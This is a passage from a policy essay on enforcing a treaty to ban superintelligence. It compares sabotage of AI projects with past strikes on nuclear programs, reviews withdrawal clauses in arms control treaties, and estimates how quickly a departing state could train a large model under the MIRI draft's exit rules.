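| Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the line | Doubtful; ordinary progress in programming also helps AI do research | Mostly, until better methods shrink training runs |
| Others can watch the line | Poorly, without access to laboratories | Well at declared sites, poorly at hidden ones |
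| States can describe the line clearly | Only roughly | Yes, as a number |
| The attacker is able to stop the project | It can probably only delay it | The same; one site is easier to destroy but harder to find |
| The attacker is willing to act | Doubtful against a nuclear power | Doubtful, though the target accepted the rule |
| The expected loss outweighs the prize | Doubtful if leaders expect world dominance | Better, since a cheat also loses the benefits of the ban |
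| Leaders weigh costs and benefits | Usually | Usually |

A ban therefore helps most with the first three conditions, which concern the line itself. It does little to make an attack more effective or an attacker more willing to risk one.

### Striking a nuclear power

Michael Mazarr, a RAND strategist, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM's basic threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." He also doubts MAIM's premise that one state could suddenly gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because he expects it to come in many uneven steps. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make a similar objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, noting that China and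 the United States seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could quickly turn a lead of months into an enormous one.

A ban would reduce the number of targets. If parties had moved their large clusters into monitored sites, an attacker would only have to destroy the hidden one. That cluster might occupy a single industrial building, but the building would still be on the territory of a nuclear power.

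Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals do much to discourage large attacks on American or Chinese AI, but that some attacks would be too small, subtle or deniable to provoke nuclear retaliation. Nobody knows where that threshold lies. Attacks small enough to conceal also tend to do less damage, so the options a government could safely use against a nuclear power are mostly the ones least likely to stop its project.

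Threats of retaliation in kind are also a weak deterrent against a state that is losing the race, because it would gladly lose its own laboratories if that meant destroying its rival's better ones. The state that is winning would reject that exchange and might threaten something worse, which would move the dispute beyond AI.

Abecassis has taken part in simulations in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. The attacks slowed both sides, but he had yet to see any amount of spying, hacking or bombing halt development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better defenses made covert sabotage impossible, the whole system would depend on threats of missile attack and become dangerously unstable.

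History gives little reason to expect Washington or Beijing to be bolder. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and they sounded out Moscow about helping. They decided against an attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

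States have attacked nuclear programs several times, nearly always in countries without nuclear weapons. These cases are the best evidence for how long force can delay a program.

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later, which defenders of the raid count as a success. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that it had backfired. Before the raid, Iraq's weapons effort was small and directionless. Afterward Saddam Hussein began a much larger secret program to enrich uranium at undeclared sites, and foreign governments learned its full extent only after the war. If she is right, the raid led Iraq to replace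 a program that inspectors could visit with one hidden from them.

Israel bombed an undeclared reactor in Syria in September 2007. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no sign that it tried to rebuild. This is the clearest success, because Syria was weak, had depended on North Korean help to build the reactor, and could not easily make another.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and reportedly built by the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Abecassis estimates that it affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and went on to install many more. The covert attack did not escalate into war.

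In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and nine days later American bombers struck the underground plant at Fordow and two other sites. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon's spokesman soon said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were in open conflict, and Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

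Diplomacy had gained a similar amount of time. The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors stayed in the country throughout. But the deal depended on political goodwill, and the United States abandoned it in 2018.

An AI project would be easier to restart than a nuclear one in some ways. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after a strike they could resume on new chips from the last copy stored elsewhere. The strike also would not erase what the engineers had learned. Replacing the chips would be harder, since few companies can make them and other countries could cut off supplies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might take a decade or more to build what it needed for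 superintelligence. They decided not to propose dismantling them because that would also end the permitted uses of AI.

Even a modest chance of losing the project could matter to a state unsure whether to cheat. In the payoff model, a chance just above one-third was enough to deter cheating when the risk of disaster was 5 percent. If spies found half of all covert programs and attackers stopped half of those, the chance would be only one-quarter.

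### Disarming or hiding

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats lead to cooperation, because nervous governments will prefer inspections to a standoff. This happened in Syria, which gave up its declared chemical weapons under threat of American air strikes, though it went on using gas.

Bombing a state, unlike threatening to bomb it, has tended to end inspections. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, as a precedent for Protective Actions. UN inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. They missed nothing important, because Iraq had already suspended its forbidden programs, but Washington could no longer check whether it had.

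The sites attacked in Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 also included facilities that the two governments had declared and opened to the IAEA. A government that studied these cases could conclude that declaring a facility helps its enemies target it. MIRI's draft asks each party to declare its large clusters and gather them into monitored sites, which would produce a list of targets.

RAND's alternatives to MAIM would make this worse for a ban. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to hide, disperse and harden their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient instead of limiting progress. These steps would make a surprise attack less tempting, but hiding and dispersing chips to protect them from missiles would also make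 it nearly impossible for inspectors to count them.

The threat of force is therefore likely to restrain weak states more than strong ones. A small country without nuclear weapons or chip factories would probably hesitate to pursue a project openly. The American and Chinese governments have less to fear from an overt strike and can conceal a laboratory, so the threat would be more likely to make them hide their programs than end them.

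A ban could reduce that incentive by making declared sites safer than hidden ones. In 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several armed crises. A superintelligence treaty could include the same promise for any data center that is open to inspectors and passes inspection. Article XII implies this promise by allowing attacks only on violators, but does not state it. The promise would also make Protective Actions easier to judge, because an attack on a listed site would be a breach by the attacker unless inspectors had already reported a violation there.

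## Leaving the treaty

A government that decided to build superintelligence could leave the treaty openly instead of violating it in secret. Nearly every modern arms control treaty lets a party withdraw by giving notice, after which work the treaty prohibited becomes legal for that party. The right to withdraw usually comes from a supreme-interest clause, which applies if extraordinary events have jeopardized the party's supreme interests. Such a clause would let a state leave the ban whenever its leaders wanted to, but they might refuse to sign a ban without one.

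### The supreme-interest clause

The wording dates from July 1963, when American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Americans wanted a way out mainly because China was not going to join and might soon test a bomb. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), former diplomats who later negotiated the NPT for Washington and Moscow, describe the talks in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The first Western draft listed the events that would justify leaving, such as a violation by another party or a threatening test by a country outside the treaty. A party that wanted to leave could also ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

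Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, disliked a list that pointed at likely violators. He argued that any state could leave when its highest interests required it, and he offered a clause based on sovereignty alone. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, the American negotiator Averell Harriman insisted that the reasons relate to nuclear explosions, because the Senate would expect it. He also wanted a time limit so that nobody could leave over an old explosion. Secretary of State Dean Rusk backed him in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Rusk thought the Soviet wording would produce a "totally illusory" treaty that either side could cancel for any reason on 90 days' notice.

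The compromise kept Gromyko's general language and added a few words for Harriman. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk, and it must give the others three months' notice. The short period suited officials who might want to resume testing. John McCone, the CIA's director, accepted 60 to 90 days but preferred less, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963).

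The words "if it decides" leave the judgment to the departing state alone. The drafters of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty copied the clause but added that the state must also notify the UN Security Council and explain which events it has in mind. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) conclude in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* that the Council may review the reasons but cannot veto the exit. West Germany and Italy, two of the countries the treaty was meant to restrain, relied on NATO for protection and wanted to be able to leave the treaty if the alliance broke up. Rusk named the end of NATO as a possible ground for withdrawal.

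Lawyers have tried to narrow the clause. A law review note, *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, accepts that each state interprets the clause for itself but argues that it must do so in good faith. No international court has enforced that limit. In the United States, the president has in practice made that judgment. When George W. Bush withdrew from a treaty on missile defense, 32 members of the House sued him, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

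A president can also use the clause to win support for a treaty at home. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* reproduces President Clinton's promise about a later treaty banning all nuclear tests. If his advisers could no longer certify a type of weapon critical to deterrence, he would be prepared to use his "supreme national interests" rights and resume testing. An American president could similarly announce what would make the United States leave a superintelligence ban, such as proof of a Chinese covert program. That might reassure the Pentagon, but Chinese officials would have to wonder what evidence the president might accept as proof.

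### Which treaties states have left

The table sets out the terms for leaving the main arms control treaties, and the departures from each.

| Treaty | Notice required | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years; no reason needed | Japan, 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Three months | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months, with reasons, also to the Security Council | North Korea, 2003 |
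| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months, with reasons | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months, with reasons, also to the Security Council | None |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Six months, with reasons | United States, 2019 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | 150 days, with reasons | Russia, 2023 |
| Open Skies, on surveillance flights (1992) | Six months | United States, 2020; Russia, 2021 |
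| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days, with reasons, also to the Security Council | None |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Six months, with reasons; no exit during a war | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 2025; Finland and Poland, 2026 |
| Cluster munitions convention (2008) | Six months, with reasons; no exit during a war | Lithuania, 2025 |
| New START (2010) | Three months, with reasons | None; Russia suspended it in 2023 and it expired in 2026 |

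**North Korea, 1993 and 2003.** In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors had asked to see undeclared sites. It complained of biased inspectors and of a long-running American and South Korean military exercise. Bunn and Timerbaev think neither complaint met the treaty's standard for withdrawal, since the exercise did not involve nuclear weapons and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. North Korea suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that only one day of the notice period remained, and left.

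The Security Council could have judged these reasons inadequate. In 1993 it did little beyond calling on North Korea to admit inspectors, and in 2003 it took no action on the country's exit, because China wanted negotiations and could veto anything stronger. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Council review would be weaker still for a ban on superintelligence, because the United States and China, the two states whose exit would matter most, each have a veto.

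**The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2002.** This treaty strictly limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the treaty kept the United States from developing protection against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but did little to resist it. Two days after the treaty ended, workers broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an agreement to ban land-based missiles with several warheads that had never taken effect. The United States left because its leaders had come to want defenses that the treaty forbade, and leaving was legal and had few consequences. A government that had joined a superintelligence ban could likewise come to want such a system if its scientists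 said they had learned to control it.

In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would leave the INF Treaty, citing a Russian cruise missile that the treaty banned. It also suspended its own obligations immediately, on the ground that Russia had broken the treaty, and Russia did the same. The treaty ended on August 2. Sixteen days later the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile beyond the treaty's 500-kilometer limit. Engineers had legally prepared for the test during the notice period, because the treaty banned flight tests and production but not research. Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles before the United States did, but dropped the promise in 2025.

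**New START, 2023 to 2026.** In February 2023 Russia declared that it was suspending New START, without withdrawing from it, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. It stopped sharing data and refused inspections. It promised to stay within the warhead limits, but American inspectors could no longer check. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, because its single permitted extension had run out. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did, but the two governments signed no agreement. Johnson (2025), writing in a Georgetown law journal before the expiry, urged the United States to keep to the limits even if Russia exceeded them, partly to build goodwill for later agreements. A state can therefore leave a treaty without using its exit clause, either by suspending its duties immediately or by waiting for the treaty to expire.

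Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine convention in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and was using mines in Ukraine. About 160 parties remain. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so, and about 110 parties remain in that treaty. These governments had complied with the treaties for years, then left openly when they felt threatened by a neighbor outside them. The states with most reason to leave a superintelligence ban might likewise be those closest to a powerful country that had refused to sign.

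Ukraine needed mines more than any of the states that left, but under both conventions a state that is at war when its notice period ends cannot leave until the fighting stops. So in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the landmine convention instead. Several parties objected that the convention does not allow this, but their objections had no practical effect.

States rarely leave treaties. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counts 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, about one for every 21 ratifications. By then, states had withdrawn from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. Many of the withdrawals were routine, as when a state left an old labor convention to join its replacement. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have about 190 parties each, and North Korea is the only state that has left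 any of them.

The great powers have a much worse record of staying in treaties. Excluding the landmine and cluster munitions conventions, states have left the treaties in the table six times since 2000, and the United States and Russia made five of those withdrawals. Most parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no serious plans for a bomb, so they gave up little by staying. The great powers left when a treaty limited something they wanted, or when they thought the other side had already broken it. A superintelligence ban would give Washington and Beijing both reasons to leave, and it could hardly survive if either did.

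Even when no state has left a treaty, some members may be violating it. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention while it was making anthrax for its missiles, and Syria belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention while its forces used gas. Cheating was easier than leaving because the Soviet Union had no inspectors to fear and Syria faced few penalties.

### Article XV of the MIRI draft

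The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues keeps the supreme-interest clause almost word for word, but attaches conditions that no existing arms control treaty has. Under Article XV, leaving would work like this:

1. The state gives the treaty's technical body 12 months' notice.
2. During that year it helps inspectors certify that, once outside, it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI.
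3. To that end, it sends every chip cluster above the 16-H100 limit, and its advanced chipmaking equipment, to places that the Executive Council approves, or makes them permanently useless.
4. After it leaves, other states may still sabotage or attack any project it starts, under Article XII.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that requiring states that leave to give up hardware goes beyond the precedents they found. There is a partial precedent from 2009, when the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to demand a right to get it back if the buyer left its inspection agreement. As a precedent for keeping states exposed to force after they leave, Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea three years after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left,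 has made similar proposals for the nuclear treaty. In Ford's summary, Goldschmidt accepts that nobody can deny states their right to leave, but argues that governments can prepare measures that discourage them from using it.

### How quickly a departing state could build

The reason for taking the chips first is breakout time, which for a ban on AI would be the time between a state's decision to build a forbidden system and its success. Suppose a state leaves with 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the chip rating that If Anyone Builds It uses, and at half of full speed, they would perform about 4.95 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

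10²⁶ ÷ (4.95 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.02 million seconds,

or about 23 days. The same chips would pass the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours.

| Chips kept (H100-equivalents, half use) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years | 40,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 234 days | 64 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 6.4 years |
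| 1,000,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | 234 days |

If the treaty required three months' notice of withdrawal, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, a state that complied until the notice period ended could finish a 10²⁶-operation training run 113 days after giving notice. Other governments could use that time to protest, impose sanctions or prepare to race, but none of these measures would stop the run without an attack. A state that violated the treaty during the notice period could complete three such runs and most of a fourth before the period ended. Inspectors might not be there to observe them. North Korea expelled its nuclear inspectors ten days before it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

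Making the notice period longer would not help much. A state that started training on the first day of a 12-month notice period could finish 15 runs before its membership ended. Notice periods worked better in older treaties because the forbidden weapons took a long time to build. The United States needed about two years after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended to put its first interceptor in a silo in Alaska, and North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon almost four years after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The INF Treaty is a closer parallel to AI because the Pentagon had its missile ready to fly within weeks of the treaty's end.

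The table also shows that the time a state would need depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run, which nobody knows. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to its chief science officer, and none of them was a superintelligence. If training a superintelligence took 10²⁸ FLOP, a state with 100,000 chips would need more than six years, and the world would have ample time to react. With a million chips, the state would need only eight months, and better methods could shorten that further.

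Article XV changes the first column. A state that had really given up all its chips above the 16-chip limit would need 400 years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. To finish sooner, it would have to get new chips from countries that had agreed not to sell any.

The difficulty is confirming that the chips are gone. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 100,000 would be 5 percent of its stock. Even if inspectors missed only the 1.5 percent that the AI Futures Project expects, about 30,000 would remain, enough to complete a 10²⁶ run in 78 days if gathered in one place. Inspectors would need to count the chips accurately from the start of the treaty, because a state leaving it would have little reason to help them find the rest.

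### Would a great power agree to this?

Article XV still gives states a formal right to leave, because no other party can refuse permission. But a state normally leaves a treaty to regain the freedom it gave up, and a state that left this one would have less freedom than it had as a member. It would have none of the large data centers that members may keep under inspection and use for medicine, business and defense. Scher and colleagues write that a state that leaves forgoes the right to AI infrastructure.

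Under the article, a state also cannot escape the duty to remove its chips by withdrawing. Helfer explains that leaving a treaty ends a state's future duties but does not excuse earlier violations. The duty to remove the chips falls within the notice year, so a state that left with its chips would have broken the agreement while still a member. Other parties could then treat its departure as a violation.

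American senators would find these terms hard to accept. By the time anyone wanted to leave, hospitals, banks and the armed forces would probably depend on the chips. The president would have to dismantle them within a year while China kept its own data centers, and the United States would then be free to build superintelligence but lack the chips to do it. The terms are also unequal because American export controls already restrict what China can buy, so China would have more trouble than the United States replacing the chips it gave up.

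The more serious problem is that leaving would disarm a state that has kept its word. Suppose American intelligence finds a covert program in China. The withdrawal clause in the 1963 test ban treaty was meant for this kind of case, because the Americans feared that another state would test. Under Article XV, however, the United States could leave only by giving up its chips, just when it felt most threatened. It would do better to stay and use the treaty's other remedies, such as an inspection or Protective Actions, but China could block the inspection in the council, and an attack on China would risk nuclear war.

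International law offers another way out, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party suspend a treaty when another party has seriously violated it. The United States relied on this rule when it suspended the INF Treaty in 2019. An American president who was sure that China was cheating would probably do the same, keep the chips and start training. China could claim that it had seen a covert American program and suspend as well. Article XV does not mention suspension, so a state might be able to avoid its exit rules, the strictest in arms control, by suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing.

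Scher and colleagues list stronger devices that they left out of the draft:

- Each government could install switches in the other's clusters that would shut them down permanently.
- Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licenses.
- Parties could put their most important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it if the owner left.

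Off switches in chips, or licenses that chips must renew to keep running, would work whether a state suspended the treaty or formally left it, because nobody would have to persuade that state to hand anything over. But an American intelligence agency would see a Chinese off switch in an American data center as a weapon pointed at the United States, as would the armed forces that relied on the data center. Licenses are less alarming, since a chip that misses a renewal can be started again later. Hackers would have strong reasons to attack both systems.

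A gentler rule might win more signatures. A departing state could switch off its large clusters on the day it gave notice, let inspectors seal them, and get them back some months after it left instead of losing them for good. The other parties would gain a fixed period in which to negotiate. The honest party in the example would still lose time, but the treaty could waive the seal if inspectors had confirmed a violation by another state, or if the accused state had refused to let them look. This would give a government a reason to admit inspectors, because if it refused, its rival could leave without having its clusters sealed. The rule would not stop a state that was willing to wait out the delay.

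### Does a right to leave weaken a ban?

Sims (1999), in *Withdrawal Clauses In Disarmament Treaties*, argues that such clauses make sense in arms control but fit disarmament badly. A limit on battleships balances two navies, and either may reasonably reconsider if the balance shifts, whereas a treaty that abolishes a weapon is meant to be permanent. A ban on superintelligence is closer to abolition, and its supporters think one state's withdrawal could kill everyone. By comparison, North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty added one nuclear power to a world that already had several.

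An exit clause can also weaken a treaty before anyone uses it. Helfer points out that states invest less in complying when they expect their partners to leave. A government that thought its rival might withdraw from a superintelligence ban would keep a team of engineers together, store the best training data and plan the training run it would start if the ban collapsed. Its rival would notice and do the same. Both could shorten the time they would need to build a superintelligence after the ban ended, without violating the treaty.

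Helfer also gives the main argument for allowing withdrawal. If a treaty is easy to leave, more states will join, and they may accept stricter rules than they would if they were joining forever. The record supports him. Harriman told Gromyko that the Senate needed a withdrawal clause, and West Germany and Italy were wary of renouncing nuclear weapons forever while others kept theirs. Neither case proves that the treaty would have failed without the clause, but the negotiators who had to win the votes believed it might.

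Leaving out a withdrawal clause would give less protection than it seems to. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization for some years, although neither organization's charter provided for withdrawal. They later returned, and the organizations treated them as members who had been absent. A state could also justify leaving by arguing that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks the most likely such change would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A frightened government may also suspend a treaty it cannot legally leave, as Ukraine did.

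Finke would nevertheless drop the exit clause if every country able to build frontier AI had joined. Otherwise he would allow exit on four months' notice, because that is the fastest anyone has built a large data center. If an outsider started to build one, members could give notice and be free to train by the time it opened. Under MIRI's 12 months' notice, they could not train until eight months after it opened, and they would have no chips. Finke wants members to be able to catch up with a rival, while Scher and colleagues want to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence and would stop the outsider with sanctions or force. A short notice period suits a treaty meant to manage a race, but if the danger is that any superintelligence would escape control, members gain nothing by catching up with the outsider.

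He would also end the agreement after five years, unless the parties had approved conditions for relaxing the limits or agreed to a two-year extension. A time-limited commitment might be easier to sign. But Finke acknowledges that companies expecting the limits to lapse could spend the final year preparing. Governments can also easily let a deadline pass, as the two parties to New START did.

Open withdrawal also warns other governments, unlike a covert program. Helfer argues that a state that announces its withdrawal and accepts scrutiny shows some respect for the law, or at least more than one that cheats secretly. For a ban on superintelligence, the warning would be the larger benefit, because other governments would know which country to watch and could start bargaining, as they did with North Korea in 1993.

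Harsh exit terms could deprive other members of the warning that an open withdrawal gives. A government that has already decided to build superintelligence may prefer to leave openly if it can keep its chips, since its engineers could then work without fear of inspectors. Under Article XV it would lose the chips, so its only realistic chance of success would be to stay in the treaty and hide the project. Even if inspectors caught nine covert programs in ten, cheating would succeed one time in ten, while leaving without the hardware would hardly ever succeed. Article XV therefore pushes the most determined states toward secrecy, and inspectors have to be good enough to find their hidden projects.
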